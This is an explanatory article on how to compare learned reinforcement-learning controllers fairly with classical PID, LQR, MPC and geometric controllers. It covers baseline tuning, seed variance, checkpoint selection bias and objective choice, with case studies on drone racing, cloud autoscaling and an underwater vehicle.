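# Comparing Learned Controllers with Classical Ones: Strong Baselines, Evaluation During Training, and Random Seeds

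## Learned and classical controllers, and how an improvement is measured

Control engineering is the design of controllers, which are devices or programs that make a machine or process behave as its operator wants, for example by holding a reactor at a set temperature, keeping an aircraft level, or moving a robot arm along a path. Most controllers in service are classical, meaning that an engineer picks a fixed rule with a few adjustable constants or derives one from the equations of the machine. Controllers can also be made with machine learning, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a neural network by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Papers that present a learned controller tend to compare it with a classical one, called the analytic baseline, and report how much better the learned controller performs.

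The performance gap between learned and classical controllers is easy to mismeasure. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gaps on quadrotors (four-rotor drones) than earlier papers had reported, once both controllers had equal access to the task, the data and the planned path.

### Plant, controller, cost and episode

The plant is the thing under control, including its motors, valves or other actuators. At time step $t$ it has a state $x_t$, a list of numbers that suffices to predict what happens next. For a cart that balances a hinged pole, a standard test plant, the state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The controller takes in the state, or whatever the sensors report of it, and returns an input $u_t$, here the force on the cart. The plant then moves to its next state,

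$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t),$$

where $f$ stands for the plant's dynamics and $w_t$ for a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. Reinforcement learning has its own words for the same objects: the plant is the environment and the controller is the policy.

A cost turns behaviour into one number, and lower is better. The quadratic cost that Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built into *safe-control-gym*, a benchmark suite for controllers of both kinds, is typical:

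$$J = \tfrac12\sum_{i=0}^{L}(x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}})^\top Q\,(x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}}) + \tfrac12\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}(u_i-u_i^{\text{ref}})^\top R\,(u_i-u_i^{\text{ref}})$$

The terms marked "ref" are the target state and the input that holds the plant there. The matrix $Q$ sets how heavily the cost penalises deviation from the target, and $R$ sets how heavily it penalises control effort, so a large $R$ favours gentle, slow control. Reinforcement learning conventionally maximises a reward, so Yuan and colleagues use the negated cost as the reward, which allows learned and classical controllers to be compared on the same quantity.

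An episode is one run of the controller from a start state to the end of the task, and its length is $L$ steps in the formula. Cost varies between episodes because start states and disturbances vary, so the measure of a controller's quality is its mean cost over many episodes.

### Three classical controllers and a learned one

PID stands for proportional-integral-derivative. With $e$ for the error, meaning the target value minus the measured one, the controller computes

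$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}.$$

The constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ are its controller gains. The proportional term pushes back against the present error. On a plant that comes to rest by itself, this term alone would settle at an offset from the target, which the integral term removes by growing for as long as any error remains. The derivative term reacts to the error's rate of change and damps the motion. PID needs a measurement, a target and the three gains, but no model of the plant. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) quotes a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. According to *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (Pachner, Otta and colleagues, 2026), engineers still set the gains of most of these loops by hand. They change the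 target abruptly, look at the response and adjust the gains by judgement. This is a sensible way to run a factory, but it doesn't ensure that the result is the best a PID controller can do.

The linear-quadratic regulator, LQR, starts from a model. It assumes linear dynamics, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, and a quadratic cost like the one above. Over a long horizon the best possible controller is then a fixed matrix times the state, $u_t = -Kx_t$, with

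$$K = (R + B^\top M B)^{-1}B^\top M A,$$

$$M = Q + A^\top M A - A^\top M B\,(R + B^\top M B)^{-1}B^\top M A.$$

The equation for $M$ is the Riccati equation, and standard software solves it. The designer must supply $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$, and the controller needs the full state at every step. For a nonlinear plant such as the cart and pole, the designer replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation near the operating point, and the controller is then optimal only for that approximation.

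Model predictive control, or MPC, also uses a model but optimises while the plant is running. At every time step a solver takes the current state, predicts the next $N$ steps, and searches for the sequence of inputs with the lowest predicted cost that respects limits on quantities such as speed and force. The controller applies only the first input, then measures the new state and solves the problem again. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) lists what the designer has to provide: a model simple enough to optimise through, a cost, the constraints, the horizon $N$, and an estimate of the cost that accrues beyond the horizon. With a longer horizon, that last estimate matters less but each solve takes more computation, so available computing power usually limits $N$.

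A policy trained by reinforcement learning has thousands of parameters or more where PID has three. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a common training method. The policy is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over inputs. PPO runs a batch of episodes with the current network and estimates, for each input tried, an advantage $A$: how much more it cost than the policy's average from that state. It then changes the network so as to lower the average of

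$$\max\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\},$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability of the input divided by the old one, and the clip function confines $\rho$ to a band around 1. If an input turned out cheap, raising its probability lowers the expression, but only until $\rho$ reaches $1+\epsilon$. Beyond that there is nothing more to win, and this keeps any single update small. PPO discards the batch after the update and collects a new one, an extravagant use of data that is affordable mainly with a fast simulator.

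PPO needs a simulator, a reward, a network design and hyperparameters, which are settings (step size, batch size, $\epsilon$) that the designer fixes before training. People call it model-free because it does not need equations in the form that LQR and MPC require. In simulation the label is a little misleading, since the simulator contains the equations and training can use them millions of times.

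These differences in what each side receives remain even in careful set-ups. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), a study of a fusion device, all controllers face the same plant family and actuator limits, but the PID law uses no model, the LQR design uses a reduced one, and reinforcement learning trains on the full-order plant. The classical side can also have the advantage. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) compares controllers for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Feedback linearization, a classical method that uses the plant's equations to cancel its nonlinearities, had the true dynamics and needed no training. Its root-mean-square tracking error was 0.146 m, compared with 0.142 m for PPO and 0.231 m for TRPO, a related learning method.

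### LQR as a reference point

In most comparisons nobody knows the lowest cost that any controller could reach, so a learned controller that beats the baseline by 10% might be close to optimal, or both might be poor. For a linear plant with quadratic cost, solving the Riccati equation gives that lowest cost. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) argues that this problem is a good test bed because new instances are easy to write down, the limits of achievable performance are easy to understand, and a complicated method that fails on a simple problem probably has a flaw.

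LQR can also reveal mistakes in an evaluation. If the model is exact, the inputs have no limits and the episodes are long, no controller has a lower expected cost than LQR. A learned controller's true improvement over LQR is then at most zero, so a clearly positive result means there is a mistake in the study's procedure. These conditions do not all hold in *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares PPO with LQR on a flexible beam whose actuators saturate. LQR design ignores saturation, so LQR is not guaranteed to be optimal on this beam and PPO could outperform it.

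Recht asked what happens when $A$ and $B$ are unknown and every method has to learn from data. His simplest case is a unit mass on a line, pushed by a force $u$. At each step the position increases by the velocity and the velocity by $u$, with a little noise added. The controller must bring the mass from position $-1$ to 0 without spending much force, and training episodes last ten steps. The classical method, which he calls nominal control, injects random inputs, fits $A$ and $B$ by least squares, and solves the Riccati equation as if the fit were exact. One episode was enough to get the model right to three digits, and the resulting controller was nearly optimal. Policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO, needed thousands of times as many samples, even though it was adjusting only two numbers, and Recht could not make it converge without two extra tricks.

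Later work supports this. Liu, Marelli and colleagues (2025) prove in *Comparative Study of Q-Learning for State-Feedback LQG Control with an Unknown Model* that fitting a model and then designing from it is asymptotically efficient, so a learning method can be virtually no more accurate when data are plentiful. With few data, the classical approach can fail. On an unstable plant with three coupled heat sources, which Recht built to resemble data-centre cooling, nominal control frequently produced controllers that failed to stabilise the real system. The model-free methods did worse still.

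Results on linear systems don't predict whether a learned or a classical controller will do better on a legged robot or an agile drone, whose dynamics are far from linear. They do provide a check on the measuring procedure, and the check takes little effort to run. *Controlgym* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) packages 36 linear industrial plants with quadratic costs and includes both model-based controllers and PPO. In its helicopter demonstration, PPO trained on 640,000 simulated steps and brought three of the four state variables to zero, while the fourth settled near $-0.1$. This is one run of example code, which is too little to judge PPO by, but the error is visible only because the right answer is known.

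### Training seeds, checkpoints and two ways of scoring

Training is partly random. A number called the training seed fixes the network's random starting weights, the start states of the training episodes and the random variation in the inputs tried. Changing only the seed produces a different controller. Recht reports an experiment with random search, a simple training method that perturbs the controller's parameters and follows the changes that help. Learning was slow in almost a quarter of 100 runs on a simulated humanoid, even with settings that he and his co-authors believed to be good.

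For a claim about a training method, the independent unit is the training seed. Running one trained controller for a thousand episodes gives a precise estimate of its mean cost, but doesn't show how good the controller from the next training run will be. PID and LQR have no training seed, so their results vary only between episodes.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the controller's parameters at one moment of training. In-loop evaluation means scoring the controller during training. At set intervals, the program pauses training, runs a few episodes and logs the mean score. Stable-Baselines3, a standard reinforcement learning library, has routines that save checkpoints at regular intervals, periodically score the current controller in a separate test environment, and keep the best one. *RLLBC-Lib* (Frauenknecht, Cramer and colleagues, 2026), a teaching library, gives students the same tools.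 This is good practice for monitoring a training run, but it becomes a problem when the best logged score goes straight into the results table.

The alternative is offline re-evaluation, in which the researcher loads the frozen checkpoints after training and runs them on fresh episodes. Unlike offline reinforcement learning, which trains or assesses a policy from logged data alone, offline re-evaluation runs the plant or simulator again.

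### The parts of a reported improvement

Let $J_B^*$ be the mean cost of the baseline after proper tuning and $J_L$ the mean cost of the learned controller, averaged over episodes and over training seeds. Both refer to the conditions in which the controller will actually work. The true improvement is $\Delta = J_B^* - J_L$. What a paper prints is an estimate, and it splits into

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + S + C + M + E.$$

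Baseline shortfall, $S$, is the baseline's cost as the researchers ran it minus its cost when properly tuned. It cannot be negative, so it can only make the learned controller look better.

Selection bias, $C$, is the luck that remains in a score chosen as the best of several noisy ones. It arises when the same episodes are used both to choose a checkpoint and to report its cost. On average, it also favors the learned controller, unless the baseline's settings were selected in the same way.

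The mismatch between scoring and use, $M$, appears when the test episodes differ from the real task, for instance because they have no sensor noise or only the training simulator's narrow range of start states. $M$ includes only the difference in how much the mismatch affects each controller's score, so it can be positive or negative, and it is zero if easier conditions help both controllers equally.

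Sampling error, $E$, comes from the finite number of episodes and training seeds. It too can have either sign, and it averages to zero.

The equation holds by definition once the researcher has specified what "properly tuned" means (with what tuning budget) and which conditions count as real use. It is useful because each source of error needs a different remedy. More training seeds shrink $E$ but do not fix a badly tuned baseline. A fresh set of test episodes removes $C$ but does not change $M$ if those episodes come from the same unrealistic simulator. Poor hyperparameters for the learned controller, by contrast, raise $J_L$ and so lower $\Delta$ itself.

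### An invented example

Suppose a baseline controller has a mean cost of 110 per episode with its default gains and 100 after tuning. The learned controller's true mean cost is 97, but it varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 3. If that variation is roughly normal, about one training run in six produces a controller worse than the tuned baseline. The cost of any one controller varies much more between episodes, with a standard deviation of 20.

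Each training run saves 50 checkpoints, and in-loop evaluation scores each one on 20 episodes. For simplicity, suppose that learning levels off before the first checkpoint, so that all the checkpoints of a run are equally good and any difference between their scores is noise.

The true improvement is $100 - 97 = 3$ units of cost, or 3% of the baseline's cost. Improvements this small occur in practice. On the underwater vehicle, PPO's error was 4 mm lower than the classical controller's, a reduction of a little under 3%.

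## Choosing the objective, the metrics and the test conditions

The invented example ranks the controllers by one number, mean cost. In practice, researchers first have to choose what that number measures and the conditions under which they measure it. They disagree about what to measure, and either choice can change which controller wins.

### Should both controllers optimise the same thing?

Kunapuli and colleagues hold that a classical controller's gains should be tuned automatically on the same reward that trains the learned controller. A learned controller is always trained extensively on something close to the final score, while engineers often set a classical controller's gains by eye. A study that scores both on the reward then compares a controller optimised for the score with one that was not. They surveyed work on quadrotor tracking and found four papers that trained a policy and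 also ran a geometric controller, a classical law with separate feedback loops for position and attitude. All four optimised the policy for the task objective, but none optimised the geometric controller for it.

The opposing view is that training a policy on the MPC cost handicaps it by removing an advantage of learning. An MPC solver has to finish within a few milliseconds, so it needs a smooth cost over a short horizon. A learning algorithm only needs the simulator to return a number after each step, and that number can reflect the real goal even when the goal is mathematically awkward.

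Matching the objectives exactly is also hard. Koryakovskiy, Kudruss and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking model-free and model-based optimal control*, tried to give reinforcement learning and MPC the same quadratic cost on a cart that has to swing up a pendulum and balance it. Using the negated MPC cost as the reward made learning very slow or unstable. The learning algorithm needed a discount factor, which shrinks costs by 1% for each step into the future, so they put the same factor into the MPC cost. The learning algorithm couldn't impose a hard limit on the cart's position, so they gave it a reward of −1000 for leaving the track. A quadratic cost barely penalises small errors, which leaves a learned controller slightly off target, so they added a shaping term that guides learning without changing which controller is best.

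After these changes, on a plant that matched the model exactly, the learned controller's average motion nearly matched the optimal one, with $R^2$ between 93% and 99.8% for the four state variables and the force. Learning cannot beat the classical controller here, just as it cannot beat LQR on an exact model. It can do so only where the model is wrong or the solver has to approximate.

### Drone racing and the case for a better objective

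The main evidence for the opposing position comes from *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023), which compares three controllers on the task of flying a quadrotor through seven gates in a fixed order as fast as possible.

Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to follow it with a quadratic cost. Contouring control also uses MPC, but follows a path that has no timetable. At each step it minimises

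$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N}\left(\|e_k\|_Q + \|\omega_k\|_R\right) - \rho\,\theta_N,$$

where $e_k$ is the deviation from the path, $\omega_k$ the drone's rotation rate and $\theta_N$ the distance covered along the path within the horizon. The weight $\rho$ sets how much progress counts against accuracy. The learned controller, trained with a version of PPO, has no path at all. Its reward at step $k$ is

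$$r(k) = \|g_k - p_{k-1}\| - \|g_k - p_k\| - b\,\|\omega_k\|,$$

which is the distance by which the drone has moved closer to the centre $g_k$ of the next gate, less a small penalty for rotation. A collision costs 10 and finishing earns 10.

Song and colleagues designed all three controllers with the same simple drone model. They tested the controllers on that model with random changes to thrust and drag, on a simulator with realistic propeller aerodynamics, and on a real drone. In simulation each controller flew from 50 random starting positions, with a 40-millisecond delay. The table gives mean lap times, with success rates in brackets.

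| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s (44%) | 5.03 s (76%) | 5.14 s (100%) |
| Realistic simulator | none (0%) | 5.34 s (20%) | 5.26 s (100%) |
| Real drone | none (0%) | 5.54 s (50%) | 5.35 s (85%) |

By lap time alone, the learned controller comes last on the simple model. Its advantage there is that it finishes.

Song and colleagues ran two more experiments to find the reason. In the first, they trained a policy on the quadratic tracking cost that the MPC used. It tracked less accurately than the MPC on both simulated models, so learning was not the better optimiser. In the second, they used the same learning algorithm to train one policy on the tracking cost and another on gate progress, without randomising the drone's parameters for either. Both flew well on the simple model, but in the realistic simulator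 the tracking policy failed and the gate-progress policy passed every gate. They conclude that reinforcement learning wins because "it optimizes a better objective".

### How far the racing result goes

The experiments show that gate progress is a better training objective for a learned controller than following a fixed timetable. They do not show whether MPC with a better formulation could match the learned controller, and in this study a human expert set the contouring weights by hand. Setting them by hand is a weak point because, as *Contextual Tuning of Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing* (2021) explains, the contouring cost does not directly encode lap time, so nobody knows in advance which weights give the fastest laps.

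Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on the earlier study, improved the contouring controller in *MPCC++* and flew it on the same track. They let the drone move freely inside a virtual tunnel that narrows at each gate. A search program then tuned eight parameters over 600 simulated episodes of three laps each, scoring them by mean lap time plus a penalty for solver failures. They also corrected the MPC's drone model with flight data from the track. On the real drone, this controller averaged 5.38 seconds with a 100% success rate, against 5.35 seconds and 85% for the learned policy. The policy's figures are identical to those Song and colleagues published, so Krinner and colleagues apparently did not fly it again.

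The difference in lap time is far smaller than the spread between laps. The difference in reliability is less certain than it looks, because Krinner and colleagues flew only ten episodes, and a controller that completes 85% of its flights would complete ten in a row about one time in five. Still, the result removes most of the gap that Song and colleagues had found. Automatic tuning alone did not do this, since the older contouring controller, tuned with the same program, succeeded in only 59% of real laps. The tunnel made the difference. Part of Song and colleagues' argument therefore still holds, since the formulation of the problem mattered more than the optimiser. Krinner and colleagues concede that their controller took much more engineering effort than a learned one.

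Gate progress reflects the real goal, minimum time, less directly than the argument suggests. When the rewards between two gates are added up, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. Slow and fast flights therefore earn the same progress per gate. Flying faster increases the total reward only because later rewards count for less and a limited episode leaves time for more gates. Song and colleagues describe all three objectives as proxies for minimum time.

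*Race to Recovery* (2026), a review of racing and drifting, describes a policy that beat the best human lap times in the Gran Turismo racing game. The policy was trained with a reward for progress along the centreline and a penalty for hitting walls, which the review equates with the contouring objective, optimised without a planner. If so, a different goal does not explain the policy's success, which may have come from training over much longer stretches than an MPC horizon covers (0.8 seconds in Krinner and colleagues' controller), or from practice under varied conditions. The review concludes that reinforcement learning now outperforms the best MPC at the limits of handling, but the lap times on Krinner and colleagues' track do not support so general a claim.

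The two positions are compatible if researchers separate the score from whatever a controller optimises internally. The score measures the task, for example by lap time and crashes, and researchers should use the same score to choose each side's settings and to compare the two sides. The internal objectives can differ, and a PID controller has none. Krinner and colleagues' MPC and the tuned geometric controller both meet this standard.

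A task-level reward can be written freely, but it may reward the wrong behaviour. In an early version of its simulator, the underwater-vehicle study *A Unified Dynamics Framework* rewarded progress along a pipeline with a right-angled bend. One vehicle cut across the bend, never coming within 1.86 m of the corner, and still received credit for 9.31 m of the 10 m route. The researchers had to change how they measured progress to make the score meaningful.

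### An autoscaler with two scores

Sometimes a task has two conflicting goals, and no single score is obviously right. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares controllers for a cloud service with changing traffic. Every 15 seconds, the controller can add or remove up to two replicas (running copies of the service), keeping the total between one and ten. More replicas cost more money, but with too few, the service misses its service-level target, which requires 95% of responses to arrive within half a second and an error rate below 5%.

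The baseline is the standard rule in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud services. It keeps processor use near 70%:

$$\text{new replicas} = \left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{CPU use in \%}}{70} \right\rceil.$$

The study compared the rule with six learning algorithms, each trained with five seeds and mostly on library default settings. Every policy trained for 50,000 steps on randomly drifting traffic and was then tested on six traffic patterns. The reward at each step was minus 0.01 per replica, with a further minus 1 if the service missed its target. The table gives cost in thousandths of a dollar, then the mean number of violations, for the rule and three of the learners.

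| Traffic | Rule | PPO | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.2 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 0.0 | 3.6 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 0.9 |
| Periodic | 2.5 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 753.5 |
| Variable | 3.2 / 10.8 | 3.6 / 12.6 | 4.1 / 1.9 | 1.1 / 791.9 |
| Bursty | 2.5 / 30.0 | 3.1 / 13.7 | 3.7 / 8.1 | 1.1 / 125.0 |
| Ramp | 3.3 / 0.0 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 4.3 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 988.6 |
| Flash | 2.1 / 15.0 | 3.0 / 19.1 | 3.9 / 18.9 | 1.1 / 300.0 |

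On bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule at a 24% higher cost. Which did better depends on how heavily violations are weighted against cost. In the training reward, one violation counts as much as running one replica for a hundred steps, and with that weighting PPO does much better. An operator who can tolerate slow responses would choose the rule.

Lowering the rule's CPU target can also make it more reliable but more expensive, because it runs more replicas. Cost should rise roughly in inverse proportion to the target, so a target near 56% would cost about as much as PPO. Zhang and colleagues call the rule calibrated, but they report results only for the default 70% target, so their data don't show whether PPO beats the rule at equal cost.

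Zhang and colleagues' summary also contradicts their tables in several places. They write that the rule has the lowest cost on all six patterns, but DDPG is cheaper on every one. DDPG always runs a single replica, which is useless on most traffic, and they exclude it for having too many violations. On constant traffic, though, it averaged 0.9 violations at half the rule's cost. They name flash traffic among the cases where learning helps, yet the rule had fewer violations there than any of the six learners. That margin is small compared with the variation between training seeds, so the flash traffic result is best read as showing no advantage for learning. They also conclude that algorithms with continuous outputs do far worse than those that choose among discrete actions, but SAC, which has continuous outputs, had the fewest violations on variable and bursty traffic. The average for the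 continuous group is very poor because it includes DDPG and TD3.

The absolute numbers also look unreliable. Zhang and colleagues define violations as a count of steps, and an evaluation lasts 240 steps, so 988.6 violations should be impossible. At the stated price, a single replica would cost $2.40 per evaluation, not a tenth of a cent. Comparisons between controllers within one traffic pattern are probably more reliable than the values themselves.

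### Access to the simulator's equations

In the underwater-vehicle study, feedback linearization had the true dynamics. With $\nu$ for the vehicle's velocity, it commands the force

$$\tau = M a + C(\nu)\nu + D(\nu) + g(\eta),$$

where $M$ is the mass matrix and the other terms are the Coriolis, damping and buoyancy forces at the current velocity and position. Substituted into the equations of motion, these terms cancel and leave $\dot\nu = a$, so the designer can choose the acceleration $a$ with a simple feedback law. A real vehicle does not come with exact equations, and the cancellation would be imperfect. The study's MPC had the same privilege: at each step it simulated 256 candidate plans, in each of two rounds, with the true dynamics.

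The researchers trained PPO and TRPO for 20 million steps each in the simulator, without giving them the equations directly, and tested the policies on the same dynamics. The policies also received the distance and direction of the nearest rock, which the feedback-linearization and PID laws do not use. PID used only the errors and hand-set gains.

Privileged access did not help feedback linearization much. The figures in the previous section follow a sentence in the study's discussion that lists three tracking errors in the wrong order. The results table gives errors of 0.146 m for PPO, 0.142 m for TRPO and 0.231 m for feedback linearization, and a separate comparison of PPO with TRPO gives the same values for those two. PPO's error was therefore 37% lower than that of feedback linearization, not 3%, and the claim that feedback linearization matched or exceeded the learned policies is wrong.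 PID also did better than feedback linearization, with an error of 0.215 m. Exact equations don't supply good gains for the outer feedback law, and the cancellation holds only while the thrusters can deliver the commanded force. Each controller had a single run, so small differences in this ranking mean little.

Testing a controller on a changed plant shows how much it depends on its simulator. Kunapuli and colleagues trained one quadrotor policy on rigid-body equations alone and another on a model that included motor dynamics and saturation, then tested both on the fuller model. The policy trained on the simpler model scored 2.9 out of a possible 15, and the other scored 13.1. The geometric controller scored about the same whichever model it was tuned on (12.7 and 12.6). Learned controllers do not always fail this way, and Song and colleagues' gate-progress policy coped with a similar change.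 But a trained network's weights can encode as much about a particular simulator as an explicit model does.

Koryakovskiy and colleagues varied the mismatch in steps by adding friction to the pendulum's hinge, which neither controller's design accounted for. With little friction, an idealised MPC with unlimited computing time had the lower cost, but at a friction coefficient of 0.09 N s/m² the learned controller did. After 5% more training on the pendulum with friction, the learned policy overtook the uncorrected MPC at 0.04. When they also gave MPC a way to estimate the friction while running, its excess cost over the optimum was about a tenth of the retrained policy's. The winner depended on the size of the model error and on which controller could correct for it.

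In the decomposition of a reported improvement, all of this belongs to $M$, the mismatch between scoring and use. Giving a classical controller the true dynamics shifts $M$ against the learned controller, while testing a learned policy in its own training simulator usually shifts $M$ in its favor. The two effects may not cancel, but testing on a plant that was not used to design, train or tune either controller avoids both.

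### What an average leaves out

Tracking studies usually report root-mean-square error, or RMSE, which depends on how long the episode lasts. Suppose a controller starts away from its target, accumulates a total squared error $A$ while it closes the distance, and then holds a constant error $e_s$. Over an episode of length $T$,

$$\text{RMSE}^2 \approx \frac{A}{T} + e_s^2.$$

Short episodes mostly measure the approach, while long ones mostly measure the final error. This matters for quadrotors because Kunapuli and colleagues found that learned controllers were better at the approach and geometric ones were better at settling.

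In the underwater study, the learned policy TD3 had the lowest RMSE, 0.055 m, but never completed the route. It drove to the corner of the pipeline and stayed there until time ran out. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* attributes the low RMSE to accurate tracking on the first half of the route, but TD3's longer episode alone could explain it. PPO finished in 6.9 seconds with an RMSE of 0.146 m, for a total squared error of 0.147 m²s. Averaged over TD3's 52 seconds, the same total would give an RMSE of 0.053 m.

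MPC is a less extreme case from the same study. It tracked better than PID, at 0.177 m against 0.215 m, but it completed only 80% of its episodes and came closer to the pipe than the safety limit allowed in 7% of them. PID completed all of its episodes without a violation.

Published results can also leave out failures. In the friction experiment, Koryakovskiy and colleagues plotted only the runs that stayed within the limit on the cart's position. The learned controller had the lower cost at a friction of 0.09 but began to break the limit at 0.12, while the idealised MPC stayed within it until 0.18. A reader who compares only the cost curves would miss that the learned controller failed first.

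The mean cost in the invented example can hide failures in the same way. Suppose the learned controller fails in one episode out of 50, at a cost of 195, and has a mean cost of 95 in the others. Its overall mean is $0.98 \times 95 + 0.02 \times 195 = 97$, as before, and the tuned baseline, at 100, never fails. A study that drops failed episodes would report an improvement of 5 instead of 3. If the true cost of a failure is more than 345, the baseline has the lower mean cost. About two in three evaluations of 20 episodes will contain no failure.

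## Tuning the classical baseline

In the invented example, the baseline's cost per episode is 110 with its default gains and 100 after tuning, and the learned controller's is 97. A researcher who compares against the default gains measures an improvement of 13 units, or about 12%, but the improvement over the tuned baseline is 3 units, or 3%. The other 10 units are baseline shortfall, $S$ in the decomposition.

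Tuning the old controller would bring most of the 12% saving for far less work than replacing it. The 12% is still arguably a fair figure, since many plants do run on default gains and would save that much by replacing the controller.

A classical baseline can underperform for reasons other than poor gains. Its control law may lack a standard term, or the engineer may have tuned it for a different task or given it less information than the learned controller had.

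### Three unequal allowances

Kunapuli and colleagues name three things that drone researchers tend to give the learned controller but not the geometric one. The first is an objective to optimise, which the previous section discussed. The second is task data. Engineers usually set a drone's gains while it hovers, because a badly tuned drone may crash on a fast path, and then keep those gains for every later task. The third is a look ahead at the next stretch of the reference path, which the drone must follow.

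The four papers in their survey that compared a policy with a geometric controller support the first complaint better than the other two complaints. In three of them, neither controller was trained or tuned on moving trajectories or given upcoming waypoints. The fourth, on a 2023 controller called DATT, trained its policy on moving trajectories and gave it upcoming waypoints, but its geometric controller was not tuned on trajectories and had an incomplete look-ahead.

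### Feedforward

A geometric controller computes a desired acceleration, tilts the drone so that its thrust points the right way, and corrects the tilt with a second loop. The outer loop is

$$a_{\text{des}} = -K_p(p-p_d) - K_v(v-v_d) + g z + \ddot p_d,$$

where $p$ and $v$ are the drone's position and velocity, the subscript $d$ marks the reference, $g$ is gravity and $z$ points up. The inner loop is

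$$\dot\omega_{\text{des}} = -K_R e_R - K_\omega(\omega-\omega_d) - \left(\hat\omega R^\top R_{\text{des}}\,\omega_d - R^\top R_{\text{des}}\,\dot\omega_d\right),$$

where $\omega$ is the rotation rate, $e_R$ the orientation error, and $R$ and $R_{\text{des}}$ the present and desired orientations. The hat turns a vector into the matrix that computes its cross product.

The feedforward terms $\ddot p_d$, $\omega_d$ and $\dot\omega_d$ command the motion that the reference requires, so the proportional and derivative terms only have to correct the remaining error.

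The outer loop shows why this matters. Let $e = p - p_d$ and suppose that the drone produces the commanded acceleration exactly. With feedforward, the error obeys

$$\ddot e + K_v\dot e + K_p e = 0$$

and dies away. Without it, the right-hand side becomes $-\ddot p_d$, so the reference's own acceleration keeps pushing the drone off course. If the reference swings as $A\sin\omega_0 t$, the error settles into an oscillation of amplitude

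$$\frac{A\,\omega_0^2}{\sqrt{(K_p-\omega_0^2)^2+K_v^2\omega_0^2}}.$$

Without acceleration feedforward, a drone tracking a swing of 1 m at 2 radians per second with $K_p = 10$ and $K_v = 5$ has an error of 34 cm. Higher gains would reduce the error, but motor lag and sensor noise limit how high they can go. An integral term is a poor substitute for feedforward because it removes constant errors, and this one keeps changing sign. When the drone hovers, the desired acceleration $\ddot p_d$ is zero and feedforward makes no difference, so a researcher who tunes in hover would not notice that it was missing.

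Feedforward needs derivatives of the path, up to the fourth for position and the second for yaw (heading). Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the next ten waypoints. The geometric controller estimates the derivatives from these waypoints by finite differences, and the policy takes the waypoints as extra inputs.

### Eight gains, tuned automatically

The two loops have proportional and derivative gains on three axes each, twelve in all. A quadrotor is symmetric in its two horizontal axes, so Kunapuli and colleagues gave those axes equal gains, which leaves eight. They tuned these by Bayesian optimisation with the search program Optuna, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. The score was the reward used to train the policy, a network with more than 130,000 parameters that learned from 200 million simulated steps.

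The tests used a plain quadrotor and one with a rigid arm, whose tip has to follow the path. In the tracking task, each coordinate of the reference, and the yaw, follows its own sine wave with random amplitude and frequency. In the other task, the drone starts some distance from a fixed point and has to hover there. Each controller flew 1,000 episodes per task, which measures variation between flights but not between training seeds.

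The table gives the mean reward on the tracking task for the drone with an arm, where the maximum is 15.

| Controller | Tuned or trained on | Look-ahead | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Moving paths, by hand | Feedforward | 13.49 |
| Geometric | Hover, automatically | Feedforward | 13.70 |
| Geometric | Moving paths, automatically | Feedforward | 13.79 |
| Geometric | Moving paths, automatically | None | 11.94 |
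| Geometric | Moving paths, automatically | Integral term instead | 11.52 |
| Learned | Moving paths | Waypoints | 13.62 |
| Learned | Hover | Waypoints | 13.49 |
| Learned | Moving paths | None | 11.56 |

Feedforward improves the geometric controller by about 1.9 points, while automatic tuning improves it by 0.3 and tuning on moving paths instead of hover by only 0.1. The policy depends just as much on its look-ahead, and when neither controller has one, the geometric controller is ahead by 0.38. A study that gave only the policy a look-ahead would report that it beat the geometric controller by 1.7 points.

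Tuning still determines the ranking here because the two best controllers perform so similarly. The learned controller beats the hand-tuned geometric controller by 0.13 and loses to the automatically tuned one by 0.17.

### Both controllers at their best

Kunapuli and colleagues then compared the best version of each controller on both drones. The second number in each cell is the standard deviation over the 1,000 episodes.

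| Drone | Controller | Reward | Position RMSE (m) | Yaw RMSE (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quadrotor | Learned | 14.20 ± 0.48 | 0.119 ± 0.05 | 0.274 ± 0.15 |
| Plain quadrotor | Geometric | 13.45 ± 1.61 | 0.158 ± 0.20 | 0.483 ± 0.29 |
| With arm | Learned | 13.62 ± 1.28 | 0.118 ± 0.05 | 0.487 ± 0.26 |
| With arm | Geometric | 13.79 ± 1.28 | 0.136 ± 0.10 | 0.405 ± 0.29 |

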